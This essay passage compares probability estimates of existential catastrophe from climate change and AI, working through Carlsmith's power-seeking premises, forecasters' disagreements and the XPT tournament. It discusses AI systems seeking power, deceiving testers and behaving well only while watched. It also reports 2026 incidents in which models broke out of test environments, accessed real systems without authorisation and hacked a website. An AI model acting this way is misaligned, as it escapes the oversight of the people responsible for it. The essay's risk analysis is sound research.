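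An estimate for existential catastrophe also needs the probability that humanity fails to recover. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a climate catastrophe a 1 percent chance of killing almost everyone. If we use that figure as a stand-in, the route through 4°C has about a 1 in 830,000 chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is hundreds of times higher, but the two conflict less than they appear to, because most of his estimate is for mechanisms that nobody has identified and that a chain of known steps therefore leaves out.

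### Whether researchers neglect the worst cases

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues called for research into how warming might cause mass death through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, and how one crisis might set off another. They also called for a single assessment that combines climate change with other global dangers.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in 2022 that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risk. They objected that climate research already pays too much attention to extreme scenarios, since thousands of studies use emissions pathways such as RCP 8.5 that the world is unlikely to follow. On this view, the apparent fall in climate risk is partly because earlier estimates were exaggerated, and less of it is due to successful policy.

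Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Most studies that use a high-emissions pathway estimate one effect, such as lower crop yields, and stop well before famine or war, so they don't examine catastrophe itself. Moderate emissions could also lead to high temperatures if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

Burgess and his co-authors have the better case on emissions. Current projections are well below the highest pathway, and the UN now uses a new set of scenarios. But their objection concerns the first step of the chain, whereas Kemp and colleagues mostly want research on the last steps. The ETH result also makes the second part of their reply look stronger than it did in 2022. More studies of crops under RCP 8.5 would not show how likely states are to fail.

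John Halstead examined the later steps at length in a 2022 report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*. He built several models of how climate change might directly cause human extinction, and struggled to get the probability above 1 in 100,000. His reasons included lower expected emissions and farmers' ability to keep raising yields. He also pointed out that plants and animals flourished in distant periods much hotter than today.

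These are strong reasons to doubt that heat or hunger could kill everyone, but weaker evidence against the death of a tenth of humanity. Animals in a hot prehistoric world did not depend on ports, power stations or fertiliser, and they had much longer to adjust. Halstead himself considered indirect effects, such as war between great powers, a larger concern than direct extinction.

Baum thinks analysts have been too quick to find uncertainty reassuring. If the expected harm is below the threshold for catastrophe, a wider range of possible harms is more likely to extend past it. He concludes that a risk should count as potentially catastrophic until someone shows that it cannot cross the threshold, or can do so only in trivially rare cases. This rule is sensible for deciding what to investigate but less useful for comparing risks, because almost any poorly understood danger would qualify,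 and qualifying does not show how probable the catastrophe is.

Baum also criticises Ord for defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential across all possible futures. Taken literally, Baum argues, this would exclude any event that leaves even a tiny chance of recovery. That seems too strict a reading of Ord, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Baum is more convincing on Ord's example of 20°C of warming, in which some coasts and highlands would remain cool enough for people to survive. This shows that survival is possible, but not how likely the survivors would be to keep a civilisation going.

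Baum also compares climate change with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Researchers widely accept nuclear winter as a global catastrophic risk, although whether lost crops would lead to collapse also depends on trade, conflict and government. He sees no reason to demand a more complete account for climate change, and he thinks much of the uncertainty comes from how these systems would interact under moderate warming. The calculation for 2 to 4°C supports his view that moderate warming is important. However, a nuclear winter would ruin harvests within a year or so, while farmers and governments would have decades to adapt to most of the warming. The same loss of food should therefore be less likely to cause mass death if it comes from gradual warming, unless a tipping point or several failed harvests in a row leave too little time to adapt.

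## The chain from advanced AI to catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would take several steps, as would mass death from emissions. Scientists can measure the first steps in the climate chain, but most of the AI steps concern machines that nobody has built yet and the people who would build them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the AI danger into six premises and gives each a probability, so forecasters who disagree with him can show which premise they doubt.

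Carlsmith first argues that an AI system that plans how to reach an objective has a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. So if people lose control of a capable system whose objectives conflict with theirs, it will work against their efforts to stop it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the clean-up.

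### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model shows reasonably accurately what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

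| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
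| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The alignment premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, since it requires aligned systems to be harder to build than misaligned ones that someone would still deploy. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, because developers select systems by their behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and monitoring it and limiting its abilities could help. Companies also have reasons to avoid systems that look dangerous, so a misaligned system would usually have to deceive its testers, or be so profitable that someone deployed it despite the doubts.

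If alignment is that hard, Carlsmith thinks serious damage is more likely than not, since some developers will be careless and others will fear falling behind. His main reason for doubt is that smaller accidents should come first and give people time to respond. He gave little thought to the last premise, which could be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future.

Most comparisons with climate change consider outcomes much worse than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith equates that amount to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Covid-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity, yet he cites an estimate that it cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14 percent beside the XPT's forecasts of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, where it looks close to the AI experts' 12 percent. But Carlsmith's figure is for a trillion dollars of damage, which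 an AI system could do without killing anyone.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his total to cover power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He also calls the estimate unstable. The product ranged from about 1 percent with low values for each premise to about 40 percent with high values, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

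### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate was above 10 percent. In a later essay, Carlsmith explained that the original figure implied something he did not believe. He had given APS systems a 65 percent chance of becoming feasible by 2070, so his probability of catastrophe if they did was

0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 0.077, or about 8 percent.

That left a 92 percent chance that people would be fine. When he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds would justify.

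A person can expect to become more worried about a danger and still think it is small. Carlsmith gives the example of passengers in a boat who think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. If they pass that point without seeing a sign, they know there is a waterfall and their risk rises to 10 percent, although they have learned nothing about its size. Carlsmith's original figures allowed for a similar rise, from 5 to 8 percent, once APS systems became feasible. But his estimate more than doubled within about a year, before such systems were feasible, and he suspects that his first estimate was simply wrong.

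Other people can't easily check a revision to a probability estimate when it comes from imagined fear. Carlsmith admits that someone with a phobia of flying should not adopt the crash probability they would give while on the plane. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. That is a good reason to trust his future view of what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason to trust his future view of whether they will take over.

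In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He had spent much of the year writing up the most promising plan he could find for aligning AI far more capable than people. The plan relied on luck or on getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem. Those systems might be unreliable or deliberately undermine the work, and people would struggle to check what they produced. Researchers also could not learn from a failure that ended civilisation.

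### Where other estimates differ

Twelve people reviewed the original report and gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median just under 3 percent. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, got 3 percent, and then raised it to about 4 percent.

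The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to assess the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median answers from May 2023. The table compares them with his own answers and those of two reviewers near the extremes, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the philosopher David Thorstad.

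| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Total each gave | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

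The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment. Their answers up to and including the damage premise multiply to 10 percent, not far below his 14 percent. Most of the disagreement is over the later premises. If Carlsmith replaced only his disempowerment figure with their 5 percent, his total would fall from 5.1 to 0.6 percent. Replacing the damage figure alone would reduce it to 2.0 percent, and replacing the catastrophe figure alone would reduce it to 2.2 percent.

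Carlsmith points out that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values, but whether it happens depends on how powerful AI systems are relative to people. Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, thinks only a narrow range of systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop. If so, an AI that can cause a trillion dollars of damage can probably do far more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the total risk at 0.5 percent, expects people to correct problems fairly easily unless AI abilities jump suddenly or the systems coordinate a long deception. In his view, many AI systems would be competing with one another, and people could restrict access to computing power and use other AI systems to help.

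Forecasters in the XPT disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI. Hadshar reports that some thought the efficiency gains would be too great to resist, while others expected people to see the danger and refuse. Each side could be right about different industries, and there is no precedent to measure.

Kokotajlo and Thorstad disagree most about the alignment premise, where their answers differ by a factor of 750. They differ by a factor of 190 on disempowerment and by a factor of less than 5 on everything else. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all. His total is one in five million, and Carlsmith offers a way to test such a confident estimate. If people expect to weigh future evidence correctly, the chance that their probability will ever rise by a factor of *x* can be at most 1/*x*. Thorstad's total would have to rise 10,000-fold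 to reach even 0.2 percent, so he should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing evidence that strong. Carlsmith adds that Thorstad now considers the number too high and doubts that estimating the risk makes sense at all.

James Fodor reaches a low number with a shorter chain. In *Critical Review of The Precipice*, a reply to Ord, he gives a 50 percent chance that someone develops AI able to outperform people at essentially everything within a century. He then gives 10 percent to each of three further steps: that the AI gains the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. The result is

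0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent,

which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Hadshar's table lists it as 0.0005 percent, apparently because someone copied the decimal and added a percent sign.

Fodor argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler and Stalin rose by taking control of existing institutions and winning followers, which Fodor thinks would be difficult for a machine without a body. He also doubts that an AI would pursue one goal without limit, since people often settle for an outcome that is good enough. Finally, he argues that an AI that took over might later change its aims, so its rule need not be permanent. This last point is the weakest, because an AI could change its aims many times without returning power to people.

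Fodor judged three of the steps "unlikely" and, as a rule, translated that word as 10 percent. If he had translated it as 20 percent, the same arguments would have given a total of 0.4 percent, eight times as high. His doubts about timelines affect the total less. He wrote that deep learning generalised poorly and would need substantially new ideas, which looks much too pessimistic now, but raising the probability of the first step to 100 percent only doubles his total.

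The sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration also focused on different links. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were about alignment, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned experts but barely affect the sceptics, who already thought the danger was small.

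### Whether many steps make the number too low

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps soon gives a small number, even when each step is fairly likely. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, and six at 50 percent give less than 2 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, argues that dividing almost any outcome into enough stages makes it look improbable. He cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50 percent chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

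Yudkowsky attributes such errors to three habits. People do not revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages have happened. They forget that an outcome can happen without every listed stage. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so each extra stage lowers the product, even if that stage is almost certain.

A simple example shows how much the first habit can matter. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe, each with a probability of 10 percent if they are careful and 90 percent if they are careless. Someone who does not know which is true gives each step 50 percent on average. Multiplying those averages gives

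0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent,

but the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5 percent.

The first failure is a sign that people are careless, so the second becomes 82 percent likely and the third 89 percent. Carlsmith's estimates rise from 40 percent on alignment to 65 percent on damage, so he made some allowance for this, but no one can tell whether it was enough.

Fodor's estimate for engineered pandemics is more exposed to the problem. He multiplies the probabilities of five steps to get a 2 in a million chance of extinction. He gives the last two steps, the failure of public health measures and the failure of medicine, a 10 percent chance each and treats them as roughly independent. But a disease that had spread despite quarantines in every country would probably leave scientists very little time to develop a vaccine. If the chance of medicine then failing were 50 percent,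 his total would be five times higher.

Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that all his probabilities did assume the earlier steps. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is fair, since one surprising election is weak evidence of how often such estimates are too low.

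The product may also be low because the event really requires many things to go wrong. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, complains that people see a low product and correct for the supposed bias without considering this possibility. He would give some weight to each explanation. For example, he thinks an AI causing a large catastrophe and that catastrophe killing everyone are separate steps that need separate probabilities.

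Carlsmith anticipated the objection and tried a version with three premises, multiplying 65, 35 and 20 percent to again get about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. The superforecasters provide a better test. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but their direct estimate that all six were true was 1 percent. Part of that gap could come from multiplying medians. Even so, comparing direct estimates instead of products shrinks the gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith from a factor of 25 to a factor of 5. The number of steps may therefore explain some of their apparent disagreement, but probably not all of it.

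The estimate also depends on the choice of final outcome. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report should examine how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. If safety requires four achievements, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of achieving all four is 41 percent and the chance of failure is 59 percent. Under this framing, adding steps makes catastrophe look more likely. Which framing is better depends on whether one success, such as easy alignment, would be enough to keep people safe, or whether they need several at once.

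### Whether a vivid story makes it too high

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. They asked another group how likely a break in relations was for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. Both groups cannot be right, because a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion.

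Carlsmith worries that his own picture of AI takeover feels like "a very specific way things could go", because he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. He thinks people can make simpler forecasts, though, such as that the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter. He adds that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are unusually worried about it.

Writing out the premises is a partial remedy, because it makes the storyteller give a probability for each detail. People can still list many different stories and treat the length of the list as evidence, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that this is the opposite error. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each 10 percent to be cautious, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the true figure for each is 1 percent, the chance of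 at least one is less than 10 percent.

### Adding other routes

Carlsmith's total excludes catastrophes in which people use AI against one another and those in which AI does harm without seeking power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six routes from hazard to harm, including weapons misuse, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, and geopolitical conflict. Its purpose is to find places to intervene, not to estimate probabilities.

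A catastrophe caused by misuse doesn't require most of Carlsmith's premises. In Chin's map, a model that could help make a weapon leads to someone releasing that weapon, and then to mass injury and death. The model doesn't need objectives of its own. One that obeyed every user would be useful to an attacker, so developers could solve the alignment problem and still face this danger. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown ways to develop biological weapons, but a model could still make known methods easier to follow.

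Gradual disempowerment is harder to describe as a chain of events, because each decision that people hand over to AI could make it harder to refuse to hand over the next. Chin distinguishes pathways with this kind of feedback from ones in which each event simply leads to the next. An analyst can still give a probability for the final outcome, but to break it into steps, they must choose where to divide what might be a continuous process.

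AI could also help start a war, for example if one country attacked because it feared a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Nuclear weapons might cause most of the deaths. The XPT's nuclear forecast would presumably include such a war, so an AI total that also included it would overlap with the nuclear forecast.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of existential catastrophe is 5 percent from power-seeking AI, 3 percent from gradual disempowerment, 2 percent from misuse and 1 percent from AI-triggered war. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

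1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 10.6 percent.

This is close to the simple sum of 11 percent. The total can be much lower, however, if the routes share causes. For example, if governments fail to regulate AI, every route may become more likely at once, and several might lead to catastrophe in the same futures. In the extreme case, the smaller risks arise only in futures where power-seeking AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway, and the total is 5 percent. With the same four probabilities, the other routes could therefore more than double the risk or add almost nothing.

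In his review, Lifland put the risk of existential catastrophe by the route Carlsmith describes at 30 percent, and the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35 to 40 percent. Other routes added 5 to 10 points, increasing his estimate by between a sixth and a third.

Misuse and war could kill many people quickly, so they matter most for estimates of global catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment might kill nobody, but it matters most for estimates of existential catastrophe. An analyst who counts only Carlsmith's scenario may therefore understate the AI risk of both kinds of catastrophe when comparing it with the risk from climate change.

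### What happened in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, many people use AI agents that outperform the best humans in some fields, so the timelines premise is true or close to true, depending on how reliably a system must plan to count as APS. The incentives premise also looks well supported, since companies are already building and selling agents, though something else could still prove more useful than an APS system.

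If both premises are certain and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the total is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10 percent.

The same change raises the product of the superforecasters' medians only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, because they already expected the systems to arrive. The remaining probabilities might need to change too. Carlsmith put the probability that alignment would be hard at only 40 percent partly because 50 years seemed a long time to make progress, and an arrival in the 2020s leaves much less time.

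There is also evidence of harmful conduct that nobody intended. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Another Fortune article (2026) described how OpenAI's agents hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines harmful conduct by a model in one of the institute's own tests.

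These incidents bear mainly on the alignment premise. They show that leading developers do not reliably prevent unintended and harmful behaviour, which is some evidence that alignment is difficult, but not that safe systems are *much* harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. An agent that breaks into a computer may only be taking a forbidden shortcut to finish its task, rather than seeking lasting power.

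No incident has come near a trillion dollars of damage. Small incidents could make such damage less likely, because they are the early warnings that Carlsmith hoped people would respond to. The public has noticed them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Fortune suggested that his post spread further than earlier warnings partly because of the Hugging Face attack. But Carlsmith expects companies to respond badly to warnings for the same reason Coxon gave, that competition makes them careless. The incidents therefore make the alignment premise somewhat more likely, but they could make the damage premise either more or less likely.

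The record contains almost no evidence about disempowerment, the premise on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most, so someone who thought in 2023 that people would stop a dangerous AI long before it took over can still think so.

### Which links can be checked

The first links in the climate chain involve quantities that remain stable long enough to measure. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way every year, so new temperature readings improve the estimate of climate sensitivity. Researchers can test an AI system too, but developers may replace it within months, and its successor may have different abilities and objectives, so even a careful study of one system provides only indirect evidence about the next.

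An AI system may also behave differently because someone is testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises but replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A misaligned system with that knowledge could behave well until seeking power became worth the risk, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, though they are still evidence. Carlsmith criticises a researcher who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". If harmful behaviour in tests raises the estimate of risk, its absence must lower it, at least slightly.

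The last links in both chains depend on how institutions respond, and the two kinds of failure differ enough that evidence about one may not apply to the other. Carlsmith cites climate change as a reason to be pessimistic about international coordination on AI. One anonymous reviewer found the comparison misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Governments should find a few AI developers easier to regulate than billions of emitters. But a country that breaks a climate agreement adds only its own share to total emissions, while a single careless AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

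## How the probabilities are obtained from people

Nobody can measure how likely governments are to fail in a famine, or to stop a dangerous AI in time, so an analyst who wants numbers for those steps has to ask people. Researchers call this elicitation, and it includes choosing the people, the wording of the question and the number format of the answer. The XPT is the most systematic attempt so far to elicit probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Its organisers also ran the experiment that gives the most reason to doubt those probabilities.

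### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the numbers available until then came mostly from Ord's table, a quick survey at a conference and scattered reports on single risks. Writers also meant very different things by AI risk, from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. The organisers therefore spent about six months writing definitions, so that any disagreement between participants would be about the same event.

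Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts. About 500 people applied, and analysts used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. They chose more AI specialists than climate change specialists because the tournament had more questions about AI.

The forecasting had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
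2. Experts worked in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each contained both kinds of forecaster, and participants revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Participants forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. They had to explain their numbers at every stage, and wrote roughly 5 million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

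### Rewards for forecasts of distant events

For questions that resolve soon, organisers can pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score if they report what they really believe. The XPT's organisers set money aside for bonuses of this kind in 2024 and 2030. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule designed for rare events such as earthquakes:

score = X log q + 1 − q,

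where q is the forecast and X is 1 if the earthquake happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the average score is p log q + 1 − q. Its slope is p ÷ q − 1, which is zero when q = p, so an honest forecast earns the most on average.

A single rare event is still very little evidence of who was right. If there is no earthquake, a forecaster who gave it probability q scores 1 − q. A forecast of 0.1 percent then scores 0.999 and a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.99, so the lower forecast wins even if the true risk was 1 percent. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking about hundreds of earthquakes. They can't do the same for human extinction, and forecasters can collect a reward only if extinction doesn't happen, in which case the lowest forecast wins.

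Few people would work harder on a forecast for $10 payable in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that tournaments on such risks must add "intersubjective" measures, which compare forecasters' answers with one another instead of with events. The XPT used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate predictions. In theory, to guess what careful people will conclude, participants have to work out what the evidence supports.

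In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of rewarding people for matching other forecasters' predictions, using questions whose answers soon became known. They divided about 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. The first group had no reward for accuracy, the second earned money for matching the actual outcomes, and the third earned money for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

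The result supports reciprocal scoring on questions where superforecasters have a good record. They have no record yet on events in 2100, and if they share a mistake, the method rewards people for reproducing it. Hadshar counts the rewards as an advantage of the XPT over ordinary surveys, but the commonly quoted figures are mostly medians of the participants' own probabilities, for which they received no direct reward.

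A prediction about forecasters can also be mistaken for a prediction about the world. If people expect 30 percent of a panel to choose an answer, that does not mean the answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which introduced a later panel of AI experts, needed a correction for an error involving this type of question.

### What the participants forecast

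The table gives median forecasts for 2100. For the totals, "experts" means all the experts in the tournament. In the other rows, it means specialists in the risk listed, except for natural causes, where it means experts generally.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
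| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | about 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

The specialists' probabilities of extinction are about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war, but the two groups agree almost exactly on natural causes such as asteroids, where past events can be counted. Karger concluded that specialists do not just give higher numbers for everything.

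The organisers also recruited climate specialists, but the results include no separate estimate for climate, and subtracting the listed causes from the totals does not provide one. For the superforecasters, the subtraction leaves about 1 percentage point of the 9 percent probability of catastrophe and more than half of the 1 percent probability of extinction. The remainder for extinction is larger than the probability they gave to extinction from AI.

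Participants who gave a high probability of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some may think, perhaps correctly, that the world is so fragile that any large shock could bring it down. Others may just be pessimistic by temperament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Either way, the correlation is a reason to take both probabilities from the same people. Suppose a pessimist gives AI catastrophe 3 percent and climate catastrophe 0.3 percent, while an optimist gives 0.3 and 0.03 percent. Both think AI catastrophe is ten times as likely. An analyst who takes the AI figure from the pessimist and the climate figure from the optimist gets a ratio of 100, and one who does the reverse gets a ratio of 1. Anyone who compares an AI researcher's P(doom) with a climate economist's estimate is mixing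 sources in this way.

### Why so few participants changed their minds

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to contribute knowledge, superforecasters to contribute skill, and the two groups to converge, but they hardly did. In the first, private stage, AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. By the end, the figures were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap fell from 5.5 points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, partly because the experts may have been responding to news during those months.

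The arguments varied in quality. In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's estimate and a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate revised their estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why four months of discussion changed people's forecasts so little. Discussion should have moved people who were weighing the evidence impartially, but it need not have moved people who were looking for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.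 The overestimation is the stronger evidence, because the pattern of forecasts could also come from people who sincerely expect the danger to come later.

Some participants blamed the format for the continued disagreement. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their team had a dozen members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls. Better conversation might have helped a little, but in the institute's smaller adversarial collaboration of 2023, which had far more guidance, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

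The groups were also unusual samples, and nobody knows the net effect on the estimates. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Karger suggests an opposite bias, because the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

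### Accuracy after three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
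| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts, who had been closer than the superforecasters on AI, were further off here. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

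Both surprises suggest more danger than the forecasters expected, but the AI one adds more. Even the experts' 0.6 million tonnes would have been only about 0.0015 percent of annual carbon dioxide emissions, so falling short of it makes no measurable difference to warming. Faster AI progress makes a takeover possible sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Combining the participants' forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual.

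But individual participants did no better than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. As with earthquakes, a forecaster who always says "no" scores well until the event happens.

The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy with the risks that participant forecast for 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. Karger had half expected this, because someone who foresees a flat line and someone who foresees an exponential curve will make similar forecasts for the first few years.

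The reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, had seemed to favour the sceptics. Hadshar reports that participants with the highest scores gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for experts. But that group included only five experts, and superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, which may be easy in a small community whose members talk a lot. Accuracy about real events has since turned out to have no link with views on risk, so a high reciprocal score is weaker evidence that someone is right about 2100.

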